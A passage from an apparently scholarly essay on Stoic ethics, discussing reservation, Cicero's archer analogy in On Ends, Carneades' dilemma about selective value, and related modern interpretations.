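In the first version, where the clause is outside, the merchant has no impulse yet. Brennan compares her to someone who reflects that she would want her leg amputated if a mad dog bit her and gave her gangrene. That person doesn't want an amputation now, even slightly, and does nothing to get one. A merchant who assented only to the first version would have to learn Zeus' plan before she could start loading.

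The second version does contain an impulse, and Brennan raises three objections to it. Let S stand for "I sail" and Z for "Zeus wills that I do not sail". The impulse then aims at "if not Z, then S".

- The Stoics did not count a conditional as true just because its second part is true. They required a conflict between the first part and the denial of the second. Sailing to Athens would therefore not be enough to satisfy the merchant's impulse, which would be aimed at the existence of a logical conflict.
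- The Stoics believed that whatever happens is what Zeus wills, so for them S is true exactly when Z is false. "If not Z, then S" is then a necessary truth, which holds whether she loads the ship or stays in bed. So does "I stay at home, unless Zeus wills otherwise", and neither can guide her.
- "If not Z, then S" is equivalent to "if not S, then Z". Wanting to sail unless Zeus wills otherwise thus becomes wanting Zeus to will otherwise unless she sails. A humble proviso has turned into an instruction to Zeus.

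The second objection is the strongest, because the first and third depend on writing the proviso as a Stoic conditional, and Brennan allows that desires with provisos may make sense on some other analysis. A defender of Inwood could compare the impulse to a bet that is void if the organisers cancel the race. The impulse would succeed if the merchant sails, fail if she is too lazy to go, and lapse if a storm closes the harbour. That is a real condition, and she can act on it. But the defender would have to replace "unless Zeus wills otherwise" with a list of outside obstacles, because Zeus' plan would include her laziness too.

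Even so, the texts favour Brennan. Chrysippus describes an impulse towards health while he does not know what will happen and an impulse towards illness once he knows it is coming, and neither impulse is conditional. Seneca attaches his provisos to predictions, promises and thoughts, never to impulses. He also says that things turn out as the sage thought they would, but not always as he wished, which would be odd if the sage's wishes could not fail. Brennan concludes that an agent who acts with reservation has an unconditional impulse, for example to sail, and a separate, hedged belief about whether she will.

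The passage from Stobaeus is harder for Brennan to explain. It says that nothing happens contrary to the sage's desire or impulse, because he does such things with reservation. Brennan points out that it also says none of the "opposed things" befalls the sage unforeseen, which implies that opposed things do befall him. He takes the first part to mean that the sage drops an impulse as soon as events rule it out, so that nothing ever conflicts with the impulses he has at that moment. Paranhos (2021) also describes the sage as continually adapting his impulses to events. Brennan's reading of "because" is slightly strained, since on his account the reservation only makes the change of mind easier. I still think this is a smaller problem than having an impulse that staying in bed would satisfy.

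Whichever reading is right, reservation does not turn desire into selection. A man who thinks money is good and says "I want this money, unless Zeus wills otherwise" still has a passion for money. To select money without desiring it, he must first give up the false judgement that it is good.

### Is "I will sail unless something prevents it" empty?

Moving the proviso from the impulse to the belief leaves a similar worry about the belief. If "something" may be anything at all, including the merchant's own laziness, her prediction amounts to "I will sail unless I don't". A narrower version, limited to outside obstacles, says more:

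| What happens | "I will sail unless I don't" | "I will sail unless something outside me prevents it" | Her impulse to sail |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sails | true | true | succeeds |
| A storm closes the harbour | true | true | fails |
| She stays in bed | true | false | abandoned |

Brennan accepts the empty version and thinks its emptiness is useful, because a sage never assents to anything that might turn out false and a tautology cannot be false. The impulse can still get her to the harbour, since she may know that it is appropriate for her to try to sail even if she never leaves.

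That explains how a sage avoids error, but a belief that is true whatever happens can't prepare anyone for a storm. Seneca's sage also thinks from the start that something could block his plans, and he knows how many obstacles there are. The belief that a storm may keep the ship in port until spring has content, and it can lead the merchant to put money aside for the winter. The narrower version in the table has content too, since it rules out laziness as an excuse, but only someone sure of her own steadiness could claim to know it.

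### A failed voyage

Suppose the merchant judges it appropriate to sail this week, knowing that she may not arrive. Epictetus also recommended a further preparation. He advised people going to the public baths to picture beforehand the others who splash, shove, insult and steal, and to tell themselves that they want both to wash and to keep their will in its natural condition. In the same way, the merchant wants both to reach Athens and to deal well with whatever happens on the way, and a storm can stop only the first.

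She still checks the hull, although she believes that fate has already settled whether she will arrive. Ancient critics objected with the "lazy argument" that there is no point in calling a doctor if fate has determined whether you will recover. Chrysippus answered that some events are fated together, as when a patient recovers because someone called a doctor. Likewise, it may be fated both that she caulks the ship and that it arrives because she did.

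On the third day a storm hits, and she turns pale. The Stoics did not hold this against anyone. The Roman writer Aulus Gellius tells of a Stoic philosopher who went pale in a storm at sea and later explained that such reactions come before any judgement. She would be afraid, in the Stoic sense, only if she assented to the thought that drowning would be bad for her. She keeps her impulse to reach Athens, because Chrysippus gave up on health only if he *knew* that illness was coming, and she does not know from a black sky that she won't arrive. So she works the pumps and throws half the grain overboard. When the mast breaks and the captain can only run back towards Egypt, she drops the aim of reaching Athens this season and tries to get everyone ashore alive.

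The risk in this attitude is that she might give up too early. A person who has trained herself to abandon impossible aims without pain may be quick to call an aim impossible when it is only unpleasant. A sage would assent to "we can't make it" only when certain, but ordinary sailors have to decide without certainty, and Chrysippus' saying doesn't specify how sure they should be.

Back in Alexandria she is poorer, and her impulse to reach Athens has failed. Brennan distinguishes this failure from the pain of continuing to want what can no longer happen, which is what the Stoics hoped to remove. He adds that selection always concerns the future. She does not have to select the storm, which is over, but she can select the lean winter to come. If she were a sage, she could feel joy at having acted well and caution about acting badly in future. The Stoics recognised no good counterpart of distress,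 since nothing bad is present to a sage. Seneca promises everyone else only that failure will hurt less if they have not promised themselves success.

She can also learn from the voyage. Navigation is what ancient writers called a stochastic skill, one that can be practised perfectly and still not achieve its result. Klein (2014) explains in *Of Archery and Virtue* that we can't infer from a navigator's failure to reach port that the navigator made a mistake, or from a safe arrival that the navigator did everything right. Failure is still some evidence of a mistake. Suppose that careful merchants lose one voyage in twenty and careless ones lose one in four, and that before sailing she put the chance that she had been careless at 10 per cent. After the failure she should put it at about 36 per cent. That is a good reason to review her decisions, though she probably did nothing wrong.

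If she finds no fault, she has nothing to repent of and should do the same again given the same information. Seneca's sage is always in this position. But suppose she finds that the captain warned her about the mast and she dismissed his warning. Then she judged badly, which for a Stoic is a real evil, unlike the loss of the grain. Her remorse would contain a true judgement of value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Stoics nevertheless held that weeping and inner shrinking are the wrong response even to something truly bad. Their view is less convincing here than it is for lost cargo. If a night of remorse makes her listen to the captain next year, it is hard to see what was inappropriate about it. A Stoic could answer that a calm resolution to do better would work equally well, but that is a question about human psychology, and the answer may differ from person to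 person.

### Effort when attention moves to the process

Epictetus told his students to use impulse "lightly" and "in a relaxed way", which may suggest that a Stoic would not try very hard. Sports psychologists, who distinguish three sorts of goal, have some indirect evidence on this. A javelin thrower with a *process goal* concentrates on throwing correctly, for instance by keeping her elbow high. With a *performance goal* she tries to reach a standard of her own, such as 50 metres, and with an *outcome goal* she tries to beat the others.

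Williamson, Swann and colleagues reviewed this research in 2022 in *The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport*. Of the 17,841 articles they found, 27 met their criteria, and they combined the results on performance in a meta-analysis. They measured effects in standard deviations (*d*), so *d* = 1 means that the average person with the goal did one standard deviation better than the average person in the comparison condition. The last column below converts *d* into a percentage, assuming that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups.

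| Type of goal | Effect on performance (*d*) | Share of the comparison group that the average person with the goal would beat |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 1.36 | 91% |
| Performance | 0.44 | 67% |
| Outcome | 0.09 | 54% |

Process goals also had a large effect (*d* = 1.11) on self-efficacy, people's confidence that they can do the task. So there is no sign here that athletes do worse when they focus on the process, and they may do much better.

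I would not put much weight on the exact size of the gap. Twenty-seven studies is a small number to divide among several kinds of goal, and a difference between pooled averages can reflect differences in the sports, the athletes or the training. The five studies based on self-regulation theory had the largest effects (*d* = 1.53), so the way researchers taught people to use their goals may matter as much as the type of goal. The review also measured performance rather than effort, and a thrower who thinks about her elbow may throw further because her technique improves, without trying any harder. Williamson and colleagues found too little evidence across studies to draw conclusions about most other psychological effects.

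They also found no significant difference between specific goals (*d* = 0.37) and non-specific ones (*d* = 0.72). "Do your best", the everyday instruction closest to the Stoic one, is non-specific. Earlier reviews of goal setting, many of them about tasks at work, had found that specific, difficult goals led to better performance than "do your best" by roughly half a standard deviation. So it remains unclear whether people who are told only to do their best try as hard as people given a specific goal.

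Having a process goal does not make someone indifferent to the result. A thrower who thinks about her elbow usually does so because she wants to win, and her coach recommends it for the same reason. A Stoic captain, meanwhile, can watch the harbour lights all night without counting his arrival as a good. These studies changed what people were aiming at or attending to. To test the Stoic claim, researchers would have to change how much the result matters to people.

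## Cicero's archer: the text, the target and the end

Cicero's archer works hard for a result that he does not count as a good. In Book 3 of *On Ends* (section 22), Cato introduces the archer to deal with a difficulty his own account of the Stoic end has just raised.

### Two ends or one?

Cato has been explaining how people come to understand what is good. An infant seeks whatever keeps her alive and sound. As she grows up, she learns to select such things, then to select them as appropriate action requires, then by settled habit, and finally in full agreement with nature. She grasps the good only at this last stage, and from then on she values the harmony of her conduct far more than the things she first wanted. Cato compares her to a man who meets someone through a friend and ends up fonder of the new acquaintance than of the friend.

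But Cato also says that all appropriate actions aim at obtaining natural things, such as health. A listener could easily conclude that there are two ultimate goods, the health a person aims at and the virtue with which she acts. The Stoics could not accept this, because they held that a life can have only one end.

Cato calls the inference a mistake and gives an example in which a man's purpose is to send a spear or an arrow straight at a mark. The man must do everything he can to send it straight. But his ultimate end, which corresponds to the highest good in life, is to do everything he can to achieve that purpose. Hitting the mark is "to be selected but not sought", in the translation quoted by Sellars in *Stoicism and the Art of Archery*.

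That last clause gives hitting the target the same status as health. The archer has a reason to try to hit it, but hitting it is not part of his end, so he does not have two ends.

Sellars compares Cicero's archer with Eugen Herrigel, who described his training under a Japanese master in *Zen in the Art of Archery* (1953). The master told Herrigel to put hitting out of his mind, on the theory that an archer who stops caring about the target shoots more smoothly and hits it more often. Sellars suggests that this answers the charge of having two goals, because it drops the external one. Dropping it would answer the charge, but Cato keeps it. An archer who had forgotten about the mark could not select hitting it, and doing "everything he can" would no longer be directed at anything.

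### A tangled sentence

The Latin of this passage is awkward, and editors disagree about what Cicero wrote. In the manuscripts, Cato says twice in one sentence that the archer's ultimate end is to do everything he can. The Danish scholar Johan Nicolai Madvig, who edited the work in 1839, bracketed the first statement, *sic illi facere omnia quae possit ut collineet* ("so for him to do everything he can to aim straight"), as a later insertion. He also changed the *sicut* ("just as") a few words earlier to *sic* ("so"). Rackham's Loeb edition, *De finibus bonorum et malorum* (1914), keeps the manuscript text and translates Madvig's version in a note. Von Arnim's *Stoicorvm vetervm fragmenta* (1903), the standard collection of Stoic fragments, also prints the sentence without brackets.

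| | Manuscripts | Madvig |
|---|---|---|
| First half | A man's purpose is to aim straight at a mark. Doing all he can to aim straight is for him what the ultimate good is for us. | A man's purpose is to aim straight at a mark. This purpose is like our ultimate good. |
| Second half | He must do everything to aim straight, yet doing everything to achieve his purpose is what corresponds to the highest good. | The same |

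In the manuscripts, the archer's purpose differs from his ultimate end. In the first half of Madvig's text they are the same, but the second half seems to separate them again. The two halves are consistent only if the archer's purpose is to aim well rather than to hit the mark, because doing everything he can to aim well is nearly the same as aiming well.

The meaning of the passage therefore depends a good deal on the verb *collineare*. Lewis and Short's *A Latin Dictionary* (1879) translates it as "to direct something in a straight line, to aim", citing this sentence, but gives a second sense, to take a right aim, for a line in Cicero's *On Divination*. There Cicero asks who could throw a javelin all day without sometimes doing it. Anyone can aim all day, so the verb in that line must mean something like hitting the mark, which a bad thrower occasionally does by luck. If it has the same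 sense in the archer passage, the archer's purpose is not wholly in his power, and the manuscripts make better sense than Madvig's text.

Repetition is also weak evidence that somebody tampered with the sentence. Cicero put the whole work together in the summer of 45 BCE. Rackham quotes a letter in which Cicero told his friend Atticus that such books were mere transcripts and that he supplied only the words. He could well have repeated himself while turning difficult Greek into Latin that quickly.

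The main point is the same in both versions, because both place the ultimate end in the doing and class the hit as something to select. An older English translation of Cicero loses this point by making the chief good itself the archer's mark, which he should try to hit by careful selection and not by mere desire. The mark is the one thing in the example that stands for something other than the good.

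### From "living in agreement" to "everything in one's power"

Cicero does not name a source for the archer. The idea behind the image closely resembles the last of the definitions of the end listed in the University of Vermont notes.

| Philosopher | The end is |
|---|---|
| Zeno | living in agreement |
| Cleanthes | living in agreement with nature |
| Chrysippus | living by experience of what happens by nature |
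| Diogenes of Babylon | reasoning well in selecting what accords with nature and rejecting its opposite |
| Archedemus | living so as to perform all appropriate actions |
| Antipater, first version | living in continual selection of what accords with nature and rejection of what does not |
| Antipater, second version | doing everything in one's own power, continually and without deviation, to obtain the preferred natural things |

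This account slightly simplifies the early history. Stobaeus says that Zeno's successors added "nature" because they thought his phrase was incomplete, but Diogenes Laertius credits Zeno himself with the longer version. Cleanthes took the nature to be followed as only that of the universe, while Chrysippus included human nature as well.

The Stoics liked to say that different descriptions referred to the same thing. Striker (2012), in *Antipater, or the art of living*, calls this habit often irritating and says it does not always make their texts easier to understand. Here the differences in wording matter. The first three definitions do not mention health or money. Diogenes includes such things as objects of selection, and Antipater's second version also mentions *obtaining* them. A man who reasons impeccably about which medicine to take, and then leaves the bottle on the shelf, arguably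 satisfies Diogenes' definition but does not satisfy Antipater's.

Cicero's archer matches the formula almost phrase by phrase. "Everything in one's own power" becomes everything the archer can do to shoot straight, the preferred natural things become the mark, and obtaining them becomes the hit. In both, the end is doing everything one can. Only "continually and without deviation" has no counterpart, because Cicero describes a single shot rather than a lifetime of shooting well.

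The Stoic Posidonius disliked this sort of definition. In a passage that the physician Galen preserved and von Arnim reprints, he complains that some people reduce living in agreement to doing everything possible for the sake of the primary natural things. He thought this was like making pleasure or freedom from trouble the target, and saw nothing noble in it. He said that such efforts necessarily accompany the end but are not the end itself.

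His complaint has some force. A merchant who hides the rot in her boat is also doing everything in her power to get money, and nothing in the wording rules her out. Antipater presumably took it for granted that only appropriate means count, but then his definition omits an important condition. Posidonius did allow that the idea, rightly understood, could help against puzzles raised by "sophists". This suggests that Stoics used it in debate, which would fit the common view that Antipater reworded the definition of the end under pressure from Carneades.

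### Skills that can fail through no fault of their own

Ancient readers would have recognised archery, like navigation, as a *stochastic* skill, from the Greek word for aiming. Klein suggests that the category may have arisen from the need to decide when a craftsman had mastered his craft. If a shoemaker with good leather makes a bad shoe, his customers can blame him, but a patient may die under an excellent doctor. Chance can also produce the result without skill, as in Carneades' example of a likeness of the god Pan that turned up in the stone quarries of Chios.

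Aristotle dealt with these cases by separating a skill's function from its end. In the *Rhetoric* (1355b) he says that the function of rhetoric is more to find the available means of persuasion than to persuade. Likewise, the function of medicine is to promote health as far as possible, since a doctor can give proper treatment even to someone who cannot recover. Alexander of Aphrodisias, in a comment on Aristotle's *Topics* that Klein quotes, likewise says that a physician who has tried everything that might save a patient has done the job, even if the patient dies. The end is still persuasion or health, so Aristotle can say that a doctor whose patient died did her job but did not achieve her end.

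Cato reverses this.

| | Aristotle's doctor | Cato's archer |
|---|---|---|
| Doing everything the skill allows | the function | the end |
| Getting the result | the end | something to select, but not to seek |

The reversal changes what makes an activity worth doing. Aristotle holds that when a skill aims at a product, the product is better than the activity. Plato's *Republic* similarly puts healing among the goods that people welcome only for their results. If nobody minded being ill, nobody would have a reason to study medicine. Cato agrees with Aristotle about what an archer has to do, but denies that the result makes it worth doing.

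Non-Stoics could also describe such skills in this way. Von Arnim prints a short discussion by Alexander that begins with the suggestion that the end of a stochastic skill is to do everything possible towards the result. Alexander objects that a doctor would then achieve her end as reliably as a shoemaker, although people distinguish the two skills precisely because doctors so often fail.

Alexander's solution is that skills have different kinds of end. In a craft like shoemaking, doing everything correctly produces the result, so the shoe can be the end. In medicine the result depends on much that the skill does not control, so the end is only to complete the skill's own work. Alexander was an Aristotelian, and his solution goes well beyond what Aristotle says in the *Rhetoric*. But he wrote more than three centuries after Antipater and does not say who first suggested it, so he may have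 got it from the Stoics.

### Does the archer resemble a Stoic?

The usual modern answer is that he does. Otto Rieth argued in 1934 that the Stoics distinguished the archer's task, hitting the mark, from his end, shooting well. A. A. Long developed the idea, and Striker, Terence Irwin and others hold versions of the same view, on which virtue is a stochastic skill whose end is its own exercise. A Stoic can then aim at health as seriously as an archer aims at the mark, without making health his end. Irwin infers that a Stoic may reasonably care how things turn out, and even be disappointed.

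Klein rejects this reading. He thinks Cato is contrasting the Stoic with ordinary archers, not likening him to them. Ordinary archers want to hit what they shoot at, and archery is worth practising because hits are useful. Cato's archer is a strange exception who proposes only to aim well. Virtue cannot resemble ordinary archery, because the Stoics denied that virtue gets any of its value from its results.

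Klein's best evidence comes from the next few lines of *On Ends* (3.24–25). There Cato denies that wisdom is like medicine or navigation, the two stock examples of stochastic skill, because the end of wisdom lies within the skill itself. Rieth thought Cato meant only to show that medicine and navigation have a different sort of end from archery. Klein finds this implausible because a gust of wind can ruin a shot just as a storm can ruin a voyage. He is right that ordinary archery and navigation are alike in this respect.

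Cato can consistently use the archer and reject the navigator. He objects to navigation because its end lies outside the skill, and he has just described an archer whose end lies inside his. A navigator whose ultimate end was to do everything she could to reach port would pass the same test. Cato also calls his example a *similitudo*, a comparison, which would be an odd word for a pure contrast.

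Klein's argument about vocabulary is stronger. Modern accounts often use "target" (*skopos*) for the external result and "end" (*telos*) for the activity, but Stobaeus reports a different Stoic usage. In his summary, which von Arnim prints, happiness is the target and obtaining happiness is the end, so a sage never misses. Seneca's use of *propositum*, the Latin word for the archer's purpose, also supports Klein. In Letter 85, Seneca says that a helmsman's purpose is to bring his ship into port, whereas a wise man's purpose is to do everything rightly, whether or not he accomplishes what he attempts. However, Alexander uses the corresponding Greek word for the external result, and Cicero did not have to follow Stoic usage.

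The Stoic texts also support Klein against Irwin on disappointment. Seneca writes in *On Benefits* that someone with a good conscience has what he wished for, and that no injustice of fortune will ever make him ask what his good intention gained. On this view, a sage would be unlikely to regret a missed shot.

But Klein goes too far when he says that the archer does not appear to care about hitting the target and intends only to aim well. Cato says the hit is something to *select*, so the archer can intend to hit the mark without desiring it, just as the merchant intended to reach Athens. Klein himself says that a rational Stoic doctor will do everything in her power to cure her patient without desiring the cure. So he disagrees with the standard reading mostly about why her work is valuable. The standard reading describes the archer's efforts correctly, and Klein is right that their value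 does not come from the hit.

### Acting and dancing

Cato's preferred models are acting and dancing. He first uses them to say that life has a definite shape that people cannot vary as they please, just as an actor has a particular part to play and a dancer particular steps to perform. He then adds that the end of these arts is the performance itself.

He immediately qualifies the comparison. One well-executed step is not the whole dance, but every right action contains all the parts of virtue, because only wisdom is complete in itself. A few sections later (3.32), he adds that in the other arts a performance is skilful only because of its result, whereas an action is wise from its first moment. He reasons that just as fear and lust are faults even if nothing comes of them, an action done from virtue is right even before it succeeds. A sage who sets out to warn a neighbour about a fire but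 collapses at her own front door has therefore acted as well as if she had arrived.

These models show where the end lies more clearly than the archer does, but they leave out the effort to get something. A Stoic who selects health still has to go to the doctor, take the medicine and check whether the fever has gone down. Cato needs the archer to illustrate that effort. Klein thinks that games, which Epictetus used as a model, show both the end and the effort.

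### Who thought of the archer?

Sellars credits the archer comparison to Antipater, citing a passage in Stobaeus. That passage gives Antipater's definitions of the end but does not mention an archer. The attribution is an inference from the resemblance between the second definition and Cicero's example.

Klein thinks the comparison more plausibly came from Carneades, and that Cato's peculiar version of the archer preserves the Stoics' reply. Carneades certainly used stochastic skills against the Stoics. In Book 5 of *On Ends*, Cicero reports Carneades' argument that no skill is concerned with itself. Medicine is the skill of health and navigation the skill of steering a ship, so wisdom, the skill of living, must also be concerned with something outside itself.

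This explains well why Cato makes a point of rejecting medicine and navigation. It is weaker evidence about archery, which does not appear in the argument as Cicero reports it. Cato uses the archer to answer an objection, but he may have supplied the example himself, as people often do when answering objections. Plutarch mocks the Stoics with a similar archer, and introduces the example as something "someone" might say, without naming anyone.

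Cicero's own views may also have shaped the passage. Brunner (2010), in *Totas Paginas Commovere?*, argues that Cicero saw Stoic ethics from a perspective likely to distort it systematically, and connects this with the criticisms in Books 4 and 5, which owe much to Cicero's teacher Antiochus of Ascalon. If so, even the worry about two ultimate goods in Cato's speech may be in a critic's words.

There is good reason to think that the idea behind the example, at least, is Stoic. Cicero says in Book 5 (section 20) that the Stoics count doing everything to obtain the natural things, even if one does not obtain them, as the only good. Antipater's definition is nearly the same. No surviving text records whether Antipater, one of his students or Carneades first used the archer as an example.

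## Carneades' dilemma and four replies to it

Cicero's archer has only one end, but the example does not explain why he should care where the arrow goes. Carneades turned this question into an argument against the whole Stoic theory. He knew the theory well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004), he studied with the Stoic Diogenes of Babylon before becoming head of the Academy, and he reportedly said, "If Chrysippus had not been, I would not have been". He wrote nothing. He argued from premises his opponents accepted to conclusions they rejected, so his arguments do not show what he himself believed.

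### The argument

No surviving text sets out the whole argument. It starts from Carneades' claim about skills, which the speaker Piso reports in Book 5 of *On Ends* (section 16). The rest can be pieced together from Cicero and Plutarch:

1. No skill is concerned only with itself.
2. Wisdom is the skill of living.
3. So wisdom deals with something other than wisdom. For the Stoics, this is the natural things, such as health.
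4. What a skill deals with is what makes the skill worth practising.
5. So the natural things make wisdom worth practising, and people have reason to pursue them.
6. Whatever people have reason to pursue either belongs to their end, as a part or a means, or is a further end.
7. So the natural things either belong to the end or form a second end. In both cases they are not indifferent.

The Stoics held that virtue is a skill, and Chrysippus called the natural things its "matter", so they had to accept the first three lines. They also agreed with Aristotle that a life has a single, complete end, which committed them to line 6. They could still reject line 4, which Piso hardly argues for. He treats the subject that wisdom deals with and the end that it tries to attain as the same thing, but they can differ. A sculptor's skill deals with marble, but nobody learns to carve for the sake of the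 marble. In *Of Archery and Virtue*, Klein argues that Carneades was recasting Stoic virtue in Aristotelian terms, as a skill that gets its value from a product.

Carneades could answer that the sculptor at least wants a statue. The Stoics preferred to compare wisdom to dancing, which leaves no product. But a dancer chooses steps that go well together, while a Stoic with a fever chooses a medicine because it tends to cure fevers. Her choice depends on the likely result, so we can fairly ask what makes that result worth choosing.

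White raises the same difficulty without comparing skills. A habit of choosing things such as health might be good because of its consequences, because the things chosen are good, or, as Kant thought, because of how the person chooses. The Stoics denied that health is good, so they could not give either of the first two answers, and they described no procedure like Kant's. It is then hard to see what makes the habit good.

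### Nine possible ends

Carneades also drew up a list of every end that a philosopher could hold. He assumed that wisdom must deal with something that attracts people from birth, and he allowed three candidates: pleasure, freedom from pain, and the natural things. The end could then be to aim at one of these, to get it, or to get it and also be virtuous. Piso names the supporters of each view:

| What attracts us from birth | The end is aiming at it | The end is getting it | The end is getting it together with virtue |
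|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | nobody | Aristippus | Callipho, Dinomachus |
| Freedom from pain | nobody | Hieronymus | Diodorus |
| Natural things | the Stoics | Carneades, for the sake of argument | the early Academy, the Peripatetics |

The list makes the Stoic position look odd, but it does not refute the Stoics, since their view is on it. As Piso points out, nobody has ever said that the only good is trying to get pleasure, or trying to avoid pain, even unsuccessfully. A hedonist who gives a party that nobody enjoys thinks the evening was a failure, however well she planned it. The Stoics have to explain why an unsuccessful attempt to get health is any different.

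The Stoics would say that the attempt is good because it exercises wisdom. But a hedonist could say the same of planning a party. The Stoics therefore need to explain how wisdom is specially connected to the natural things. They based the connection on nature, which they thought was rational and had given people an impulse towards health.

### One goal for life and another for action

Plutarch states the dilemma most sharply in *On Common Conceptions* (*Moralia* 1071A–B). He says it is strange for a life to have two goals, and stranger still for it to have one goal while every action in it serves another. He thinks the Stoics have to accept one of these.

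Suppose a sick woman takes medicine. For a Stoic her end is to select well. If she takes the medicine in order to recover, then her action serves recovery, which is not her end. This is the stranger of Plutarch's two possibilities. If she does not take it in order to recover, her selecting must have some other purpose, and she has acquired a second goal. (If the purpose of selecting well is just to select well, the account looks circular, which is a separate objection.)

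The first possibility is less absurd than Plutarch makes it sound. A chess teacher may try to win every game against a pupil, even though she plays in order to teach. But we can explain how trying to win helps her teach, and Plutarch is entitled to ask the Stoics for a similar explanation.

Cicero presses the point in Book 4 of *On Ends* (sections 39–48). He complains that the Stoics give people two tasks instead of one by telling them to adopt some things and desire others. He thinks the Stoics must end up agreeing with one of two students of Zeno. If they ignore the natural things, they agree with Aristo, who saw no difference between health and sickness. If they take account of these things but leave them out of the end, they agree with Herillus, who according to Cicero set up two ultimate goods and so gave people two rules of life. Cicero's solution is to count everything worth adopting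 towards a single total. He adds that if the highest good consisted in choosing, it would still be directed at getting something else, whereas someone who has the highest good should lack nothing.

He supports this by imagining a vine that has the art of growing vines as one of its own faculties. That faculty would regard itself as the noblest part of the plant, but it would still want everything that the roots and leaves had needed before. Reason, Cicero says, likewise arrives in a creature that already has a body, and takes over the care of the whole. Nature does not discard the human body once reason has developed, as it discards the blade of corn once the ear has grown.

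The story shows that a rational creature should look after its body, which no Stoic except Aristo denied. To show that the condition of the body is part of the creature's happiness, Cicero must also assume that whatever wisdom looks after belongs to the highest good, and that assumption is close to what he set out to prove.

### Do the Stoics and Aristotelians differ only in words?

The easiest way out would be to admit that health is a good. Plutarch reports a joke that Zeno, who could not pass off his "preferred" things as either good or indifferent, was like a man who could sell his sour wine as neither wine nor vinegar.

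Carneades claimed that the Stoics and the Peripatetics disagreed about goods only in their choice of words. Cicero's teacher Antiochus made this claim central to his history of philosophy. He held that Plato's early successors and Aristotle shared one ethical doctrine, which Zeno learned from Polemo, a head of the Academy, and then disguised in new vocabulary. Modern historians disagree about how much Zeno took from Polemo. Harold Cherniss, who edited Plutarch's essay, notes that Max Pohlenz rejected Antiochus' account, while Kurt von Fritz defended the part about Polemo as substantially correct.

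In Book 4, Cicero makes fun of the new vocabulary. He asks whether an advocate could end his speech by telling the jury that exile and confiscation are not evils but merely things "to be rejected", or whether a speaker could tell the Roman people, with Hannibal at the gates, that slavery and death are no evils. He also cites a letter on how to endure pain that Panaetius, a leading Stoic, wrote to a friend. Panaetius never said in it that pain is not an evil, though that would have been the most effective thing to say.

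These examples show that Stoic doctrine made poor oratory, and perhaps that Panaetius had doubts. A better test of whether the dispute is only about words is a case in which the two sides give different answers. Antiochus held that virtue is enough for a happy life but that health and other external goods make it happier. Suppose one of two equally wise sisters goes blind. Antiochus would say the sighted sister is now happier. A Stoic would say they are equally happy, and that the blind sister has lost nothing she should grieve over. This is a real disagreement, and it affects how a blind woman should think about her life.

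The Stoics also had a moral reason for excluding health from the goal of life. According to Plutarch, Chrysippus argued that justice cannot survive if pleasure is the goal, though it could if pleasure were only a good. Klein, following Terence Irwin, applies this reasoning to Aristotle's view that happiness includes both virtue and external goods. If money is part of happiness, someone who wants to be happy has a reason to steal. Antiochus could reply that virtue always outweighs the money, but the Stoics seem to have doubted that anyone could guarantee this, since an immoralist can always propose a larger sum.

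The charge still has some force as applied to action, because Antiochus and a Stoic would both send for the doctor and give much the same reasons. The Stoics need to explain how selective value can give someone a reason to act without being goodness under another name.

### Four accounts of selective value

Modern scholars have proposed four main accounts, which differ in what a sage would say when asked why she is taking her medicine.

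| Selective value is | Why the sage takes her medicine | Reply to Carneades |
|---|---|---|
| a very small amount of goodness | She will be slightly better off if she is healthy. | Health is part of the end. |
| usefulness for virtue | Health will help her to be virtuous. | Health is a means to the end. |
| a value separate from happiness | Health is worth pursuing in its own right. | Health is a second object of pursuit. |
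| evidence about what to do | Nature usually intends people to look after their health. | Health neither belongs to the end nor forms a second one. |

### A very small amount of goodness

Cato's comparison of health to a lamp in sunlight suggests that health has the same kind of value as virtue, but far less of it. Some modern descriptions also suggest this, such as Michael Frede's remark, quoted by Klein, that a sage who fails to get what she was pursuing suffers "a very minor loss".

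Cicero agrees that some things are too small to notice, but he uses this idea against the Stoics. He argues that if a man who has lived enjoyably for ten years gets one more enjoyable month, the month is a good thing, even though its absence would not have spoiled his life. Cicero thinks bodily advantages are like the month, not the lamp.

The Stoics cannot use this account. Suppose virtue is worth a million points and a year of health is worth one. Then enough years of health, spread over enough people, would outweigh one person's virtue. To prevent this, one could let health count only between lives that are equal in virtue. Write each life as a pair, with virtue first and health second, using 1 for having each and 0 for lacking it. The life (1, 1) is then better than (1, 0), and (1, 0) is better than (0, 1). No amount of health can now outweigh virtue, but the healthy sage is still better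 off than the sick one, as Antiochus said.

The Stoics ranked (1, 1) and (1, 0) equally for happiness but told people to select (1, 1). A small amount of goodness cannot explain both, since it should put (1, 1) higher in both rankings. That explanation also conflicts with the difference in kind that Cato insists on in Book 3 (section 34).

### A means to virtue

Frede also wrote that a rational person can desire natural things only "as mere means to the good", and Glenn Lesses developed this idea at length. Lesses relied partly on a passage in Diogenes Laertius that describes one sort of value as a power contributing to the life according to nature. For Lesses, natural things matter because they help a person develop morally. A child first wants food and safety, and by pursuing them she gradually forms the concepts that virtue requires.

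This would explain why selective value never conflicts with virtue. If a man wants money only as a means to becoming virtuous, he has no reason to steal it, just as someone who wants a ladder only to pick apples has no reason to cut down the apple tree to build it.

But the same passage of Diogenes says that indifferents contribute nothing to happiness, and happiness for a Stoic consists in virtue. White had already written in 1990 that this kind of interpretation seemed to have no evidence behind it. Klein adds that Lesses misreads his other main text, a passage in which Cicero distinguishes things that accord with nature from things that produce them. Cicero means that money is a means to health, and both are merely preferred indifferents.

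Klein accepts that virtue needs indifferents of some kind, as a painter needs paint. A person who had nothing to select could not select well. But sickness supplies material for good choices just as health does, so this need gives no reason to prefer health.

Lesses' account of children may well be true, since a starving child has little chance to learn philosophy. It would give parents a reason to feed their children, but it would not give a sixty-year-old sage, who acquired her concepts long ago, any reason to treat her pneumonia, though the Stoics thought she had one.

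### Something worth pursuing apart from happiness

Irwin accepts that the natural things are objects of pursuit in their own right. He says the Stoics distinguished a person's end, which is happiness, from her objectives, which can also give things value. A sage pursues health because it belongs to a natural life, and she does not need to show that such a life makes her happier. Irwin admits that this will sound odd to anyone who thinks, like Aristotle, that happiness must include everything a rational person cares about.

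The account explains why the archer tries to hit the mark, and it fits the ancient reports that some things are preferred for their own sake. Even Klein, who rejects the account, says it is hard to fault on narrowly textual grounds. White objects that Irwin leaves the end and the objective unconnected. If happiness has nothing to do with the objective, it is unclear why a tendency to pursue the objective should count as virtue.

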